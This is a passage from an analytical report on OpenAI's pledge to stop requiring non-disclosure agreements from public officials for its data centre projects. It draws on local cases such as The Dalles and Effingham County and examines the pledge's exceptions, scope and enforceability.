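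Amazon says its cooling systems there will use water for less than 13 percent of the year, mainly in the hottest periods. This is consistent with the five-million-gallon figure, because the site could use a lot of water on each of those days. Residents could have asked about this before February if officials had been free to discuss it.

The evidence from Memphis, Tennessee, is much weaker than that from Tucson, where reporters obtained the contracts. Noël writes that Elon Musk's company xAI bound government officials with NDAs over its Colossus data centres in Memphis, that shell companies took part in the negotiations, and that residents learned of the project only weeks before it began operating. She doesn't say who signed the NDAs or when. xAI was one of six companies that declined to answer NBC News' questions about NDAs or didn't respond.

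If Noël is right, Memphis is the most extreme of these cases, because a few weeks is too short for almost any public review. Residents had reason to want one, since the gas turbines powering an xAI data centre in South Memphis give off formaldehyde and pollutants that contribute to smog, according to NBC, though the company has promised to stay below the limits.

### What the secrecy changed

Secrecy delayed scrutiny. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, for example, at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated Applied Digital's deal signed NDAs. At a town hall in June 2026, after the board had approved the deal, officials and company representatives said an outside study had found the environmental impact would be negligible. The audience booed when they admitted they wouldn't release the study.

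The board's director, Ralph Hennessy, said Applied Digital had required the NDAs. Its chief executive said the company generally lets local officials decide how to involve the public. Residents who asked why they had heard so little could therefore get different answers from the board and the company.

In Botetourt County, Virginia, officials withheld information even after making their decision. In September 2025, the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply water to a site where Google apparently plans a data centre. When the *Roanoke Rambler*, a local news outlet, asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out how much water the site would use, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). The Virginia Coalition for Open Government reported that the authority released the records only after months of dispute and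 thousands of dollars in legal bills. When two other Virginia counties refused to give Bonds water and electricity records, he petitioned a court. Before the hearing, both agreed to release them, which suggests that they had little confidence in their reasons for refusing.

There is less evidence that secrecy changed people's decisions, but it affected at least one family's. In Mason County, Kentucky, the Huddlestons signed a contract to sell their land for $60,000 an acre, then learned from neighbours that a data centre would go there. They asked the county's development authority to release them from the sale and its confidentiality clause. Delsia Huddleston Bare told NBC that if it was artificial intelligence, she didn't want it anywhere near her.

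Secrecy can also hurt the developer. In Saint Charles, Missouri, an unnamed technology company was behind Project Cumulus, a proposed 440-acre data centre. The mayor, Dan Borgmeyer, was bound by an NDA and said he pleaded with the developers for months to let him share details. They refused, citing competition. Thousands of residents campaigned against the project, and its backers withdrew. In August 2025 Saint Charles became the first American city to ban data centre construction for a year. Openness might not have saved the project, but the mayor evidently thought it would help.

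Some NDAs do little harm, and little for the company, because a property deed can reveal what they hide. When Amazon bought land for a data centre in Kline Township, Pennsylvania, the recorded deed revealed the buyer. A man who had signed an NDA told Spotlight PA (2026) that after this "everybody knew it was Amazon anyway", though he still didn't disclose the company's role until after the announcement. In mid-August 2026 the planning commission was still considering the project, and the township's supervisors had not yet voted on it. Residents knew who the buyer was in time to object, and some did.

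Some elected officials in Minnesota now refuse to sign the agreements, according to Minnesota Reformer's *Want an AI data center in your city?* (2025). Refusing keeps an official free to speak, but it doesn't oblige the company to tell him anything, as Perez found in Tucson. It also achieves little if a colleague can sign for the whole government.

People in the industry increasingly see the agreements as a risk. Bisnow reported that NDAs were becoming political liabilities, and the Uptime Institute noted growing criticism of them. But the cases can't show that NDAs cause opposition, because residents also fought the data centres in DeForest and Port Washington, Wisconsin, where local officials had signed none. Reporters are also more likely to cover a secret project that residents oppose than one that opens without trouble.

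The most plausible explanation is that an NDA gives the developer time, which is most valuable if officials can finish the main approvals before the news gets out. That worked for Applied Digital in Rapides Parish. In Tucson, the news got out while the city council still had to vote, and residents already worried about water then had a reason to distrust officials' reassurances.

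## What the exception still lets OpenAI keep secret

A secrecy agreement mostly gives a developer time before its plans become public, and OpenAI's exception could preserve some of that time. The exception allows "narrow protections covering legitimate security information, trade secrets, or proprietary or competitively sensitive information". Information has to fit only one of those categories. The wording doesn't define them, set a date when the protection ends, or specify who decides what belongs in each. Neither Deutscher's nor EconoTimes's summary of OpenAI's commitments mentions a definition or a time limit.

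"Protections" is also vaguer than "agreements". It could mean a confidentiality clause in a land contract, or a request that the county black out a page before releasing a document. Deutscher took the sentence to mean that OpenAI will seek these protections instead of NDAs. On that reading, OpenAI would stop using NDAs but still have several other ways to keep the same information secret.

### The four categories

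Security information is the easiest category to justify keeping secret, and federal law offers a good model for it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity transmission, has a rule protecting "critical energy/electric infrastructure information". The rule covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that could help someone plan an attack on the energy system, but not information that only gives a facility's general location. It doesn't govern a county's files on a data centre, but the same distinction would work there. OpenAI could keep its substation's wiring diagram confidential, but not which road the campus will stand beside.

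Another federal law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, protects security information that companies voluntarily submit to the Department of Homeland Security. A local government that receives such information from the department can't release it under its own records law. But the Act wouldn't let OpenAI hide a zoning application by sending the department a copy. Santa Clara County in California made a similar argument to avoid releasing its digital map of land parcels, and a state appeals court rejected it in 2009. The court held that the Act restricts governments that receive information from the department, not those that submit it.

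Trade secrets have the clearest definition. Nearly every state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. Under the act, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because it is secret and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Information fails the first test if other people can readily find it out by proper means. A new way of cooling densely packed AI chips could easily pass both tests.

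A land buyer's identity is harder to classify as a trade secret. Keeping it secret is valuable before the sale, as the asking prices around Meta's Louisiana site suggest. But anyone can find it out once a deed in the company's name is on record, so even if a court accepted it as a trade secret, it would stop being one within months.

OpenAI has a good reason to want trade secrets in the exception. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right in it. If an OpenAI engineer showed a county inspector an unreleased cooling design without a written confidentiality agreement, a competitor could later argue that the design was no longer a trade secret. A total ban on confidentiality terms would therefore put OpenAI's trade secrets at risk, and might lead it to show inspectors less.

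"Proprietary information" has no settled meaning, and companies use the term for everything from chip designs to slide decks. Virginia's public-records law has long had an exemption for "proprietary information" that a business gives a public body for economic development. In 2014 the state's supreme court interpreted "proprietary" in a different exemption in the same law, in a dispute over a climate scientist's emails at the University of Virginia. The court read the word broadly, as referring to ownership, and declined to limit that exemption to cases of financial harm. If "proprietary" in OpenAI's pledge means only that OpenAI owns the information, it covers almost everything the company could give a county.

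"Competitively sensitive" is just as open-ended. Antitrust lawyers use the phrase for prices, costs and plans that rivals shouldn't share with one another, but that doesn't settle what a county may tell its residents. The idea can be read broadly. Texas's records law, for example, exempts information that would give an advantage to a competitor or bidder. In *Boeing v. Paxton* (2015), the Texas Supreme Court let Boeing use that exemption to withhold parts of its lease with a public port authority in San Antonio, including the rent. The court held that the information only had to give a competitor some advantage, not a decisive one.

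Texas governments then used the ruling to withhold much other information. The city of McAllen refused to disclose what it had paid the singer Enrique Iglesias to perform at a holiday parade. In 2019 the legislature made the main terms of most government contracts public again. The exemption was not intended to protect a singer's fee, but it was loosely worded and officials applied it literally. OpenAI's wording is at least as loose.

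Stacie McDonald, the developers' communications adviser, told Saxena that at an early stage developers want to hide which properties they are considering, who might lease space, how they would finance the project and what the engineering plans show. She mentioned trade secrets only when discussing some of the designs. The rest could stay secret only as "proprietary" or "competitively sensitive" information, and neither category is defined.

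### Whether a contract can override a public-records law

An official can't sign away the public's right to see a record. When the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, was investigating academic cheating at Florida State University, it put documents on a secure website and let the university's lawyers read them only after signing a confidentiality agreement. In *NCAA v. Associated Press* in 2009, a Florida appeals court ruled that the documents were public records, and that a government agent's promise to keep them private didn't change that. Washington state's supreme court had ruled the same way on such promises in 1978. These rulings concern two states' laws, but the principle is widely accepted, and company NDAs usually reflect it by making an exception for disclosures the law requires.

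In some places, an NDA can still help a record qualify for an exemption from disclosure. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and for decades many courts asked whether releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The US Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An NDA provides that assurance. The ruling binds federal agencies, not counties, but Virginia's exemption for proprietary information also depends on a promise of confidentiality from the public body.

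If OpenAI stopped seeking promises of confidentiality for ordinary project information, it would also weaken the argument for withholding that information under laws like Virginia's, but it keeps that argument if it seeks the same promises by labelling the information "proprietary".

An exemption in a records law also tends to protect secrets less than a contract does. These laws often let officials withhold a document without forbidding them to release it. Oregon's main exemption for trade secrets applies "unless the public interest requires disclosure in the particular instance". OpenAI's exception has no such test. A county commissioner who had signed an agreement protecting competitively sensitive information couldn't reveal it even if the public badly needed to know, unless the agreement allowed that.

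An NDA could stop a commissioner from mentioning a document at a public meeting even when no exemption applies and the county must release it to anyone who asks. A resident would then have to know that the document exists and roughly what to ask for.

### Google's water in The Dalles

The Dalles, a small city on the Columbia River in Oregon, fought for more than a year to keep secret how much water it had supplied in 2020 to Design LLC, a Google company. The *Oregonian* newspaper asked for the figure on 24 September 2021, and the city refused, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022) records the request and how the dispute ended.

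The newspaper appealed to the county's district attorney, who can review such refusals under Oregon law. He found that the city hadn't shown that Google's water use was a trade secret, and ordered it to release the records. The city sued the newspaper and its reporter, Mike Rogoway, to block the release. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose lawyer defended the newspaper, calls this a "reverse public records lawsuit" in *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon’s city of The Dalles*, because the government sued the person asking for the records. Google had agreed to pay the city's legal bills and gave it more than $100,000, according to Moss (2022), in *We Now Know How Much Water Google’s Oregon Data Centers Use*.

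The city sued just before a council vote on a $28.5 million water agreement with Google, according to SEJ's *The Dalles Sues To Keep Google’s Water Use A Secret*. Google was considering two more data centres in the city. The council approved the agreement in November 2021, 13 months before residents learned how much water the company's existing data centres used.

The mayor said Google "was concerned about competitors knowing how they cool their servers". Cooling methods can be valuable and Google did try to keep the figure secret, so this is a recognisable trade-secret argument, but it's a weak one for an annual water total. To infer a cooling design from that number, a competitor would have to know at least how many servers were running, how much heat they gave off and how much of the water went to other uses. Comparing daily readings from individual meters with the weather would reveal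 much more.

No judge decided whether the exemption applied. Google changed its mind about secrecy, and the city and the newspaper settled in December 2022. The city agreed to release Google's annual totals across all its meters for 2012 to 2021 and to pay $53,173 towards the newspaper's legal costs. It will also release later annual totals to anyone who asks, though it kept the right to claim trade-secret exemptions. Neither side conceded its position on the exemption, and they can still dispute the release of individual meter readings.

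The figures explain why residents might have wanted them before the vote:

| Year | Google's water use in The Dalles |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 233.3 million gallons |
| 2020 | 279.8 million gallons |
| 2021 | 355.1 million gallons |

Google's water use in The Dalles rose by 52 percent in two years. It had nearly tripled in five, to more than a quarter of all the water the city used, according to *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* (Rogoway, 2022). Google then told the Associated Press that it would no longer treat water use at individual sites as a trade secret anywhere in the country, and it has since published such figures in its environmental reports. The original secret was therefore probably not worth much to competitors, although it was clearly worth something to Google while the council was deciding.

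The city's case rested on a records exemption, not an NDA. If Google had made the same NDA promise in 2021, the city could still have refused the request and Google could still have paid for the lawsuit. OpenAI's pledge doesn't stop it from asking officials to claim an exemption, or from funding them when they do.

OpenAI's separate commitment to publish each site's water use would have helped more, at least for data centres that were already running, but less for the two that Google hadn't built yet. Even Google's new policy didn't settle whether planned use would be disclosed, as the blacked-out water contracts in Botetourt County later showed.

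### An invented campus

In this invented example, OpenAI wants to build a campus in Alder County that it would own and operate. The campus would need up to 900 megawatts of power and use 120 million gallons of water a year, and the county is considering a 20-year property tax cut for the project. The table covers six facts about the project when OpenAI first talks to county officials. The third column gives the most that OpenAI could plausibly claim under the exception.

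| Fact | Would a broad NDA hide it? | Could the exception hide it? | Does OpenAI promise to publish it, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's name | Yes | Perhaps, until OpenAI has secured the land | In effect, when it publishes the local compact; no fixed date |
| Site | Yes | Perhaps, for the same period | In effect, in the local compact; no fixed date |
| Peak power demand | Yes | Perhaps, as a clue to computing capacity | Not expressly; it promises to publish electricity use, which nobody can measure until the site is running |
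| Yearly water use | Yes | Perhaps, if it would reveal a cooling design | Yes for actual use, once the site is running; no fixed date for a forecast |
| Tax-break terms | Yes | Perhaps, while OpenAI is bargaining with other counties | Not in its announcement; the Blueprint asks lawmakers to make such terms public |
| Building security layout | Yes | Yes | No |

The security layout is the only information that clearly falls under the exception. OpenAI has promised to publish construction plans before operations begin, but it could leave out guard posts and camera positions without violating the spirit of that promise.

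OpenAI has promised to involve residents while plans can still change, and they can't help plan a campus if they don't know who is building it or where. The promise therefore limits how long OpenAI can keep its name and the site secret, but it sets no deadline. OpenAI could hold several months of private talks in Alder County, buy an option on the land and then identify itself to residents, and still argue that it had involved them early enough. Whether that is true would depend on what the county had already agreed to.

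Peak power demand could stay secret, which is easy to overlook because the Compact seems to cover it. Suppose the campus has a peak of 900 megawatts and runs at 80 percent of that on average. Residents could work out the 720-megawatt average from its annual use of about 6.3 million megawatt-hours, but not the peak. The utility has to build for the peak, which determines whether the county needs a new power line, so residents would need that figure before the vote.

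However, OpenAI would have trouble persuading Alder County that the 900-megawatt peak is sensitive and must be kept from competitors, because it has already announced the capacity of its much larger sites in Georgia and Ohio in press releases. It could still say that it wants to choose the day of the announcement, but that reason concerns publicity and doesn't fit any of the four categories.

Water is similar. For its project in Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI said it would publish the expected water use once the site design was final. This is a useful precedent because residents can use a forecast before anything is built, but a company can finish its design after the council has voted. To get the 120-million-gallon estimate before the vote, Alder County would have to ask for a provisional figure and make clear that it was one.

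The tax break may be the most likely to cause trouble. OpenAI could argue, much as Boeing did, that competitors would benefit from knowing its costs, or that the next county would demand whatever Alder County got. Both claims may be true, but the tax break is the county's money. OpenAI's Blueprint also proposes making the terms of government tax incentives public, and its August letter about Texas made a similar promise for that state. The company could hardly ask an official to hide terms that it wants lawmakers to publish. But neither document sets a deadline for Alder County, so the terms could still be kept secret until after the vote.

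### How narrow the wording is

If read in OpenAI's favour, the exception could restore most of the secrecy of a broad NDA during early talks. The company's interest in a county is competitively sensitive because other buyers and landowners could exploit it. The power demand hints at computing capacity, the financing is proprietary, and disclosing the tax offer would help rival counties. OpenAI could put each of these in a separate confidentiality term, call every term narrow, and leave officials with little they could discuss, without openly contradicting the pledge's text.

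A strict reading gives more weight to the word "narrow". OpenAI would have to identify particular documents or details, explain what harm their release would cause, and give up the protection once that risk had passed. "Proprietary" and "competitively sensitive" would cover information similar to the trade secrets and security plans listed before them, such as a supplier's confidential price for a transformer, but not basic facts about the project.

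Noël, writing for Public Citizen, thinks the public should at least know any data centre's developer and operator, size, expected water and energy use, power source, proposed financial incentives, and noise and light. On the strict reading, OpenAI couldn't hide any of this from residents who were about to lose their chance to object. On the generous reading, it could hide most of it for a while, though even then hiding the noise and light would be hard to justify.

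The strict reading is better. Lawyers usually avoid interpreting an exception so broadly that it cancels the rule, and they often interpret a vague term in a list by the more specific terms beside it. OpenAI also presented the sentence as a change in how it deals with officials, and very little would have changed if the exception covered the company's name, the site and the public subsidy until the vote.

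But the wording doesn't require OpenAI to accept the strict reading, and the company will usually write the first draft of any confidentiality term. OpenAI could have prevented the problem by listing facts that are never confidential once a public body has to vote, or by setting an end date, as Tucson's form does.

A county attorney can ask for the same things when OpenAI proposes a protection. A two-page term that lists the security drawings and one cooling design, and lets officials discuss everything else, would be narrow in any ordinary sense. A term that covers "all competitively sensitive information" wouldn't be, because a commissioner couldn't tell from it whether she could say how much water the campus would use.

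## Which sites and negotiations the promise covers

OpenAI's commitments apply to future American sites that it both owns and operates, according to EconoTimes and Sataua. Most of the large data centres that other companies are building for OpenAI don't meet that condition.

The NDA clause is one item in a list that OpenAI drew up for its own campuses, so it probably doesn't free county officials to talk about a site that Oracle will run for OpenAI. Some coverage leaves this condition out. 凤凰网's *OpenAI调整数据中心选址政策* (2026), which relays a Reuters report in Chinese, describes the promise as covering talks about future data centre sites in general, which could mislead people who live near an Oracle-run site.

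The promise covers only data centres that OpenAI both owns and operates. It wouldn't apply if OpenAI owned a building and paid Oracle to run it, or if OpenAI ran a building that it rented.

### Who owns OpenAI's data centres

OpenAI called its approach to building "intentionally partner-centric" in OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Partners such as Oracle are building and own much of its data centre infrastructure, 凤凰网 reports, and reserve the capacity for OpenAI. The main sites look like this:

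| Site | Developer and, where known, owner | Operator | Does the promise cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe develops | Runs on Oracle's cloud | No, it is already running |
| Saline Township, Michigan (over 1 GW) | Related Digital develops | Oracle | No |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage develops, with Oracle as a partner | Vantage or Oracle | Almost certainly not |
| Milam County, Texas (1.2 GW) | SB Energy builds; Milam County Data Center LLC owns | SB Energy | No |
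| Pike County, Ohio (about 8 GW) | SB Energy builds and owns | SB Energy | No |
| Effingham County, Georgia (3.2 GW) | OpenAI develops; ownership unsettled | Undecided | Unclear |

The biggest site, in Pike County, is the one the promise most clearly excludes. OpenAI wrote that SB Energy will "build, own, and operate the data center" and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Because OpenAI is only the tenant, SB Energy could ask every official in the county to sign an NDA without OpenAI breaking its promise.

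TechDefused's *OpenAI and SoftBank commit $1bn to SB Energy* reports that OpenAI agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy, which operates the Milam County site, when it signed the lease. The investment doesn't make OpenAI the site's owner. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation names Milam County Data Center LLC as the owner of a $470 million building there, and states that the tenant isn't funding it.

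The promise does not cover Saline Township because Oracle will operate the site there and supply its computing to OpenAI, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle confirms AI data center buildout in Michigan*. Reuters' *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025) reported that the site is part of a joint 4.5-gigawatt expansion by Oracle and OpenAI.

The Saline, Milam and Pike sites, which the promise doesn't cover, total more than 10 gigawatts, compared with 3.2 gigawatts at Effingham, which it may cover. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's number for Pike counts only the power for the computers, while its number for Effingham is the power the utility will deliver, but this difference is too small to explain the gap.

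OpenAI has a fair reason for the limit. A tenant doesn't usually run the talks with a county, and may sign its lease after they finish. But OpenAI has made other promises in Pike County as a tenant, and it could add a clause on NDAs to the Ohio Community Compact it plans to write there. As a customer planning to rent 8 gigawatts for 20 years, it can also ask its landlord not to bind the county commission to secrecy.

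### Whether Effingham County qualifies

Effingham is the only site in the table that could meet both conditions. It is the first data centre where OpenAI is leading the design and development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (2026). But in July OpenAI said it still had to work out the financing and the "operating model", among other things. It had also not yet identified who would build and operate the campus, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI plans 3.2GW Georgia data centre campus*. If OpenAI sold the buildings to an investor and leased them back, or hired another company to run them, the promise would not cover Effingham.

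Even if OpenAI keeps the project, it might not legally own the campus at first. The land belongs to the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority, a public body that recruits employers. Georgia's development authorities often grant a tax break by holding legal title to a property and leasing it to the company until the break ends. If Effingham's deal works that way, the authority could hold the title for the first 15 years. That would be a poor excuse for breaking the promise, since OpenAI would control the campus in practice, and a careful definition of "owns" would rule out the excuse.

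Effingham should count as a "future" site. OpenAI announced it in July 2026, before the Compact, but doesn't intend to start construction until early 2027. The company also used Effingham to illustrate its new commitments in November, so it would struggle to argue that they don't apply there.

### The NDA that OpenAI used there

Effingham also provides the clearest evidence that OpenAI itself has used NDAs with officials. The company "insisted" that county officials sign them while it compared several locations, according to AJC's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026). Brandt Herndon, who runs the development authority, confirmed in the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input* that the authority had signed one. The agreement stopped officials from discussing the project before the announcement.

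OpenAI released Herndon from his own NDA on 13 July 2026, according to public records described in The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026). The signing date isn't public, but OpenAI first met the authority on 30 October 2025, so the NDA probably lasted no more than eight and a half months.

Herndon said at a town hall in April 2026 that the authority was not actively considering a data centre project, the Effingham Herald reported. The Current GA found that he had been talking to OpenAI several times a week that year. A promise not to discuss a project doesn't normally require an official to suggest that no project exists. The NDA also left officials free to discuss data centres in general, as AJC reported, but the county manager, Tim Callanan, thought a public discussion was unnecessary because the zoning rules were strong enough.

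Several people who knew about the deal hadn't signed an NDA, so a ban on NDAs wouldn't have affected them. Roger Burdette, an elected county commissioner, told The Current GA that he and others kept quiet because they didn't want to scare OpenAI away.

Residents also learned little when OpenAI released Herndon. The authority emailed notice of its 21 July meeting to seven people, and the agenda called the data centre "Project Gateway". The day before the meeting, county officials told the local newspaper about the deal on condition that it publish nothing until the day after the vote. Three OpenAI representatives attended the meeting, but nobody from the general public did. The authority voted unanimously for an agreement that halves the campus's property tax for 15 years. The agreement commits OpenAI's affiliate to invest $4 billion in each of five phases, a total of $20 billion, which is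 less than the $30 billion TechRadar reported.

Herndon was free of his NDA for the eight days before the vote, but the public still heard nothing. If OpenAI had made its promise a year earlier, he could have answered questions in April. But he and the commissioners would still have had the same reasons to please the company, and OpenAI's promise doesn't stop it from agreeing with officials on when to announce a deal.

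Residents had few other chances to find out about the project. By April 2025, the commissioners had made data centres a permitted use in the county's industrial zones, so OpenAI needed no rezoning and the county had no reason to hold a rezoning hearing. Opponents have since asked a judge to void the land deal, alleging that the authority broke open-meetings and public-records laws (Effingham Herald, *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*, 2026).

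There is no comparable record of an NDA between OpenAI and officials at the other five sites. The confidentiality agreements at Port Washington were between OpenAI's partners and a state agency. OpenAI's posts about Abilene and Pike County don't mention NDAs, but a company would be unlikely to publicise one, so officials there may have signed some.

### Agreements signed before November 2026

OpenAI worded its promise as what it "will not" do, which does not cancel agreements it already has. Herndon's release came before the promise and was unrelated to it. OpenAI considered several locations before it chose Effingham, and if it asked for the same secrecy elsewhere, officials in the counties it passed over could still be bound.

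Those old agreements could matter at new sites. In April 2026 OpenAI said it and its partners were evaluating possible locations across the country. Suppose a county signed a broad NDA with OpenAI that month, and the company decides in 2027 to build and run a campus there. The campus would plainly be a future site, but OpenAI wouldn't have asked anyone there to sign an NDA since making its promise.

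Whether the promise covers this county depends on which version applies. "Will not use" arguably covers it, because a company that holds officials to an old NDA is still using it. The Compact's version, "will not require", is easier to get around, because OpenAI imposed its requirement before it made the promise. OpenAI could settle this by writing to every official who has signed and releasing them from everything except the listed secrets. Pima County drafted a letter with a similar purpose, addressed to companies that held its older NDAs.

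The Effingham County project will show how OpenAI treats talks that began before the promise and continue after it. The county commissioners unanimously approved the site plan on 17 November, twelve days after OpenAI published the Compact, but construction still needs further approvals (Statesboro Herald, *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes*, 2026). They also postponed a decision on a moratorium on future data centres until January (Van Brimmer, *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*, 2026). OpenAI's side had told them that it would settle many engineering details later, in the development plan. County staff will therefore see a lot of new technical material, and OpenAI will have to decide what to ask them to keep confidential.

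### Developers, affiliates and brokers

A developer often starts dealing with a county long before OpenAI does. In Pike County, SB Energy had already announced a $40 million community agreement when OpenAI joined the project in August 2026. If a developer in that position had also signed a broad NDA with the county, and OpenAI then leased the data centre, OpenAI's promise would not affect the NDA, because OpenAI would neither own nor operate the data centre.

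If OpenAI bought the site and ran it, the promise would apply, but the NDA would be in the original developer's name. A buyer can take over a developer's contracts along with its land. OpenAI would clearly be using the NDA if it took it over and enforced it. It would have a better defence if the officials still owed secrecy only to the developer, though residents would know just as little. The promise doesn't address either situation. The simplest fix would be for OpenAI to buy only if the officials are released from the NDA.

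OpenAI's own affiliates are an easier case, because the promise only makes sense if it includes them. A Delaware company called Octans GA LLC signed the Effingham agreement for OpenAI, and Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026) shows that Octans's representative also spoke for OpenAI before the commissioners. If affiliates didn't count as OpenAI, a campus that Octans owned wouldn't be one that OpenAI "owns", and OpenAI could take any site out of the Compact by putting it in an affiliate's name. If they do count, the promise also limits the NDAs that Octans can ask for.

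It is harder to tell whether the promise covers NDAs that brokers request. Georgia Power contacted Effingham officials in autumn 2025 on behalf of a large technology company that was looking for a site, and arranged the first meeting. There is no evidence that the utility asked for an NDA. If a broker signed one as OpenAI's agent, OpenAI would be a party to it under ordinary contract law. If the broker signed in its own name to protect its own business, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had used no NDA, but officials would still be unable to talk during the first months, before residents had heard of OpenAI's interest.

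### Which bodies count as public

OpenAI promised not to use NDAs with "public officials", without limiting this to local ones. The promise should therefore cover governors, legislators, state commerce department staff and federal officials. It won't cover the project on Department of Energy land in Pike County, because SB Energy owns and operates it.

State officials can keep talks private without signing an NDA. Representatives of OpenAI and Georgia Power met Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, in his office on 6 May 2026. Neither OpenAI nor the governor's office would tell The Current GA what they had discussed, because it was a "private meeting".

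A lawyer could also argue that the Effingham authority signed its NDA as an organisation, and an organisation isn't an official. That argument would make the promise meaningless, since an agency can only keep a secret if its staff do. OpenAI should treat an NDA with a public body as an NDA with its officials.

The promise doesn't cover privately owned utilities, because their employees aren't public officials. Georgia Power (2026) announced that it would serve the Effingham site, but the contract's full terms aren't public. The two companies sent a 100-page draft to the state's Public Service Commission six days before the development authority voted. The commission can review the contract but can't veto it. OpenAI could keep its promise while the price it pays for power stayed secret. City-owned utilities are different, because public employees run them.

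The pledge's worst gap is that it may not cover private companies that negotiate for the public. In 2016 the Effingham authority voted 7–1 to make the property company Broe and its partner OmniTRAX its "sole and exclusive agent" for nearly 2,600 acres of public land under a 75-year agreement. Broe can market the land, negotiate over it and sign contracts on the authority's behalf, the Effingham Herald reported. OpenAI negotiated with Broe separately, and county officials weren't privy to those talks. If OpenAI and Broe had signed an NDA, it would have covered negotiations over public land, but Broe's managers are not public officials in any ordinary sense.

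Beaver Dam's development corporation, which signed the NDA with Meta's shell company, is formally private. But in *State v. Beaver Dam Area Development Corporation* (2008), Wisconsin's supreme court held that it resembled a government body closely enough for the state's open-meetings and public-records laws to apply to it. The court considered the corporation as a whole, including its public funding and purpose. By that reasoning, its staff should count as public officials under OpenAI's promise.

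Broe is less likely to pass such a test because it is a commercial developer with its own money at stake. OpenAI could avoid the question by extending its promise to anyone who negotiates on behalf of a public body. A county that has hired a firm like Broe could also bar the firm by contract from signing a broad NDA when dealing with the county's land.

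## How the promise could be checked and enforced

If OpenAI asked a county commissioner to sign a broad NDA, it would be breaking its promise, but it probably wouldn't be breaking the law. OpenAI published the promise on its own and received nothing in return, so the promise isn't an ordinary contract, and a resident who sued over it would probably lose.

Neither Sataua nor Deutscher mentions a penalty, an outside auditor or a formal complaints procedure in their summaries of the Compact. The closest provision they describe is the local contact, who Deutscher writes is there to answer residents' questions. A person who answers questions about noise may never see the company's contracts with officials.

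OpenAI has gone further in Georgia. In July it said it would pay an independent auditor to verify that it keeps all its commitments there, Axios reported. It plans to publish the audits every year, according to Data Centre Magazine's *How a 3.2GW AI Campus in Georgia is Community-First*. This could be useful because OpenAI could show the auditor agreements that residents don't know exist. But OpenAI announced the audits more than three months before the NDA promise, so it would need to confirm that they cover NDAs too.

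Companies normally pay their own auditors, but financial auditors work to standards set by others, and investors can sue them. No such standard exists for checking whether a company has kept officials quiet. A company may also never hire the auditor it promised. In 2005 the developer of Atlantic Yards, a huge arena and housing project in Brooklyn, agreed with eight local groups to hire an independent compliance monitor, but never did.

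The limits on NDAs that OpenAI's Blueprint proposes to lawmakers would solve much of the problem, but only in states that pass them.

The promise might still help an official who had signed a broad NDA and then talked. If OpenAI sued, the official could argue that he had relied on its public promise. The argument might fail, especially if the NDA had a clause replacing all earlier promises. But suing would require OpenAI to explain in open court why it was enforcing a kind of contract it had publicly pledged to stop using, which it would probably want to avoid.

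### What would give it legal force

The most direct way to enforce the pledge is to write it into a development agreement, a contract between a local government and a developer that sets out what the developer may build and must provide. The local government could then sue for breach and ask a court to order OpenAI to comply. Residents usually couldn't enforce the clause themselves, because American courts tend to presume that members of the public can't enforce a government's contract unless the contract gives them that right.

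Enforcing a promise about secrecy would be especially awkward, because the county would have to sue over an NDA that its own officials had signed, and some of them might prefer to keep it hidden.

The two sides sign a development agreement near the end of their talks. By then an NDA will already have kept most of the talks secret, so a promise about future NDAs would come too late. The agreement should have OpenAI declare that neither it nor anyone acting for it has an NDA with the county's officials or agents, apart from those in an attached list. If the declaration were false, the county could claim damages or, if the agreement allowed it, cancel.

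Damages for eight months of secrecy would be hard to calculate. The contract could set a sum in advance, but courts won't enforce one that looks like a punishment. A more useful remedy might be to suspend the next approval until the county has published the NDA and held a new hearing.

A community benefits agreement gives residents more control. It is a contract between a developer and local groups, which typically agree to support the project in return for jobs, housing or money. If the developer breaks it, the groups can sue, usually for an order to comply. But they can't bargain over a project they don't know about. Enforcement also depends on who signs. At Atlantic Yards the developer funded some of the groups, which gave them little reason to go to court over the missing monitor.

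A tax-incentive contract, like the one OpenAI has in Effingham, can put more money at stake. It can include a clawback, which lets the public body take back some of the tax break after a breach. The development authority could then sue for the money or reduce the following year's tax break.

Clawbacks usually concern jobs and investment. In 2020, for example, Wisconsin refused to pay tax credits to the electronics maker Foxconn, which had hired too few people and wasn't building the factory described in its contract. Governments could write a similar clause about secrecy, but Effingham's authority has already approved the tax break and would need OpenAI's consent to add one.

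A state law is the strongest option. It could void broad NDAs with officials, freeing anyone who had signed one to talk. It could let the attorney general seek fines and let any resident sue to see the agreement, with the company or the agency paying the legal bill if the resident won. It would apply from the first phone call, before a county has any contract with OpenAI, and could also cover the developers and landlords that OpenAI's promise leaves out.

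A council doesn't have to wait for any of this. Before it votes, it can ask OpenAI to list its confidentiality agreements and delay the vote until the company answers. This costs nothing and doesn't require a lawsuit, but it would have worked less well in Effingham, where OpenAI didn't need a rezoning vote.

### The Georgia and Ohio compacts

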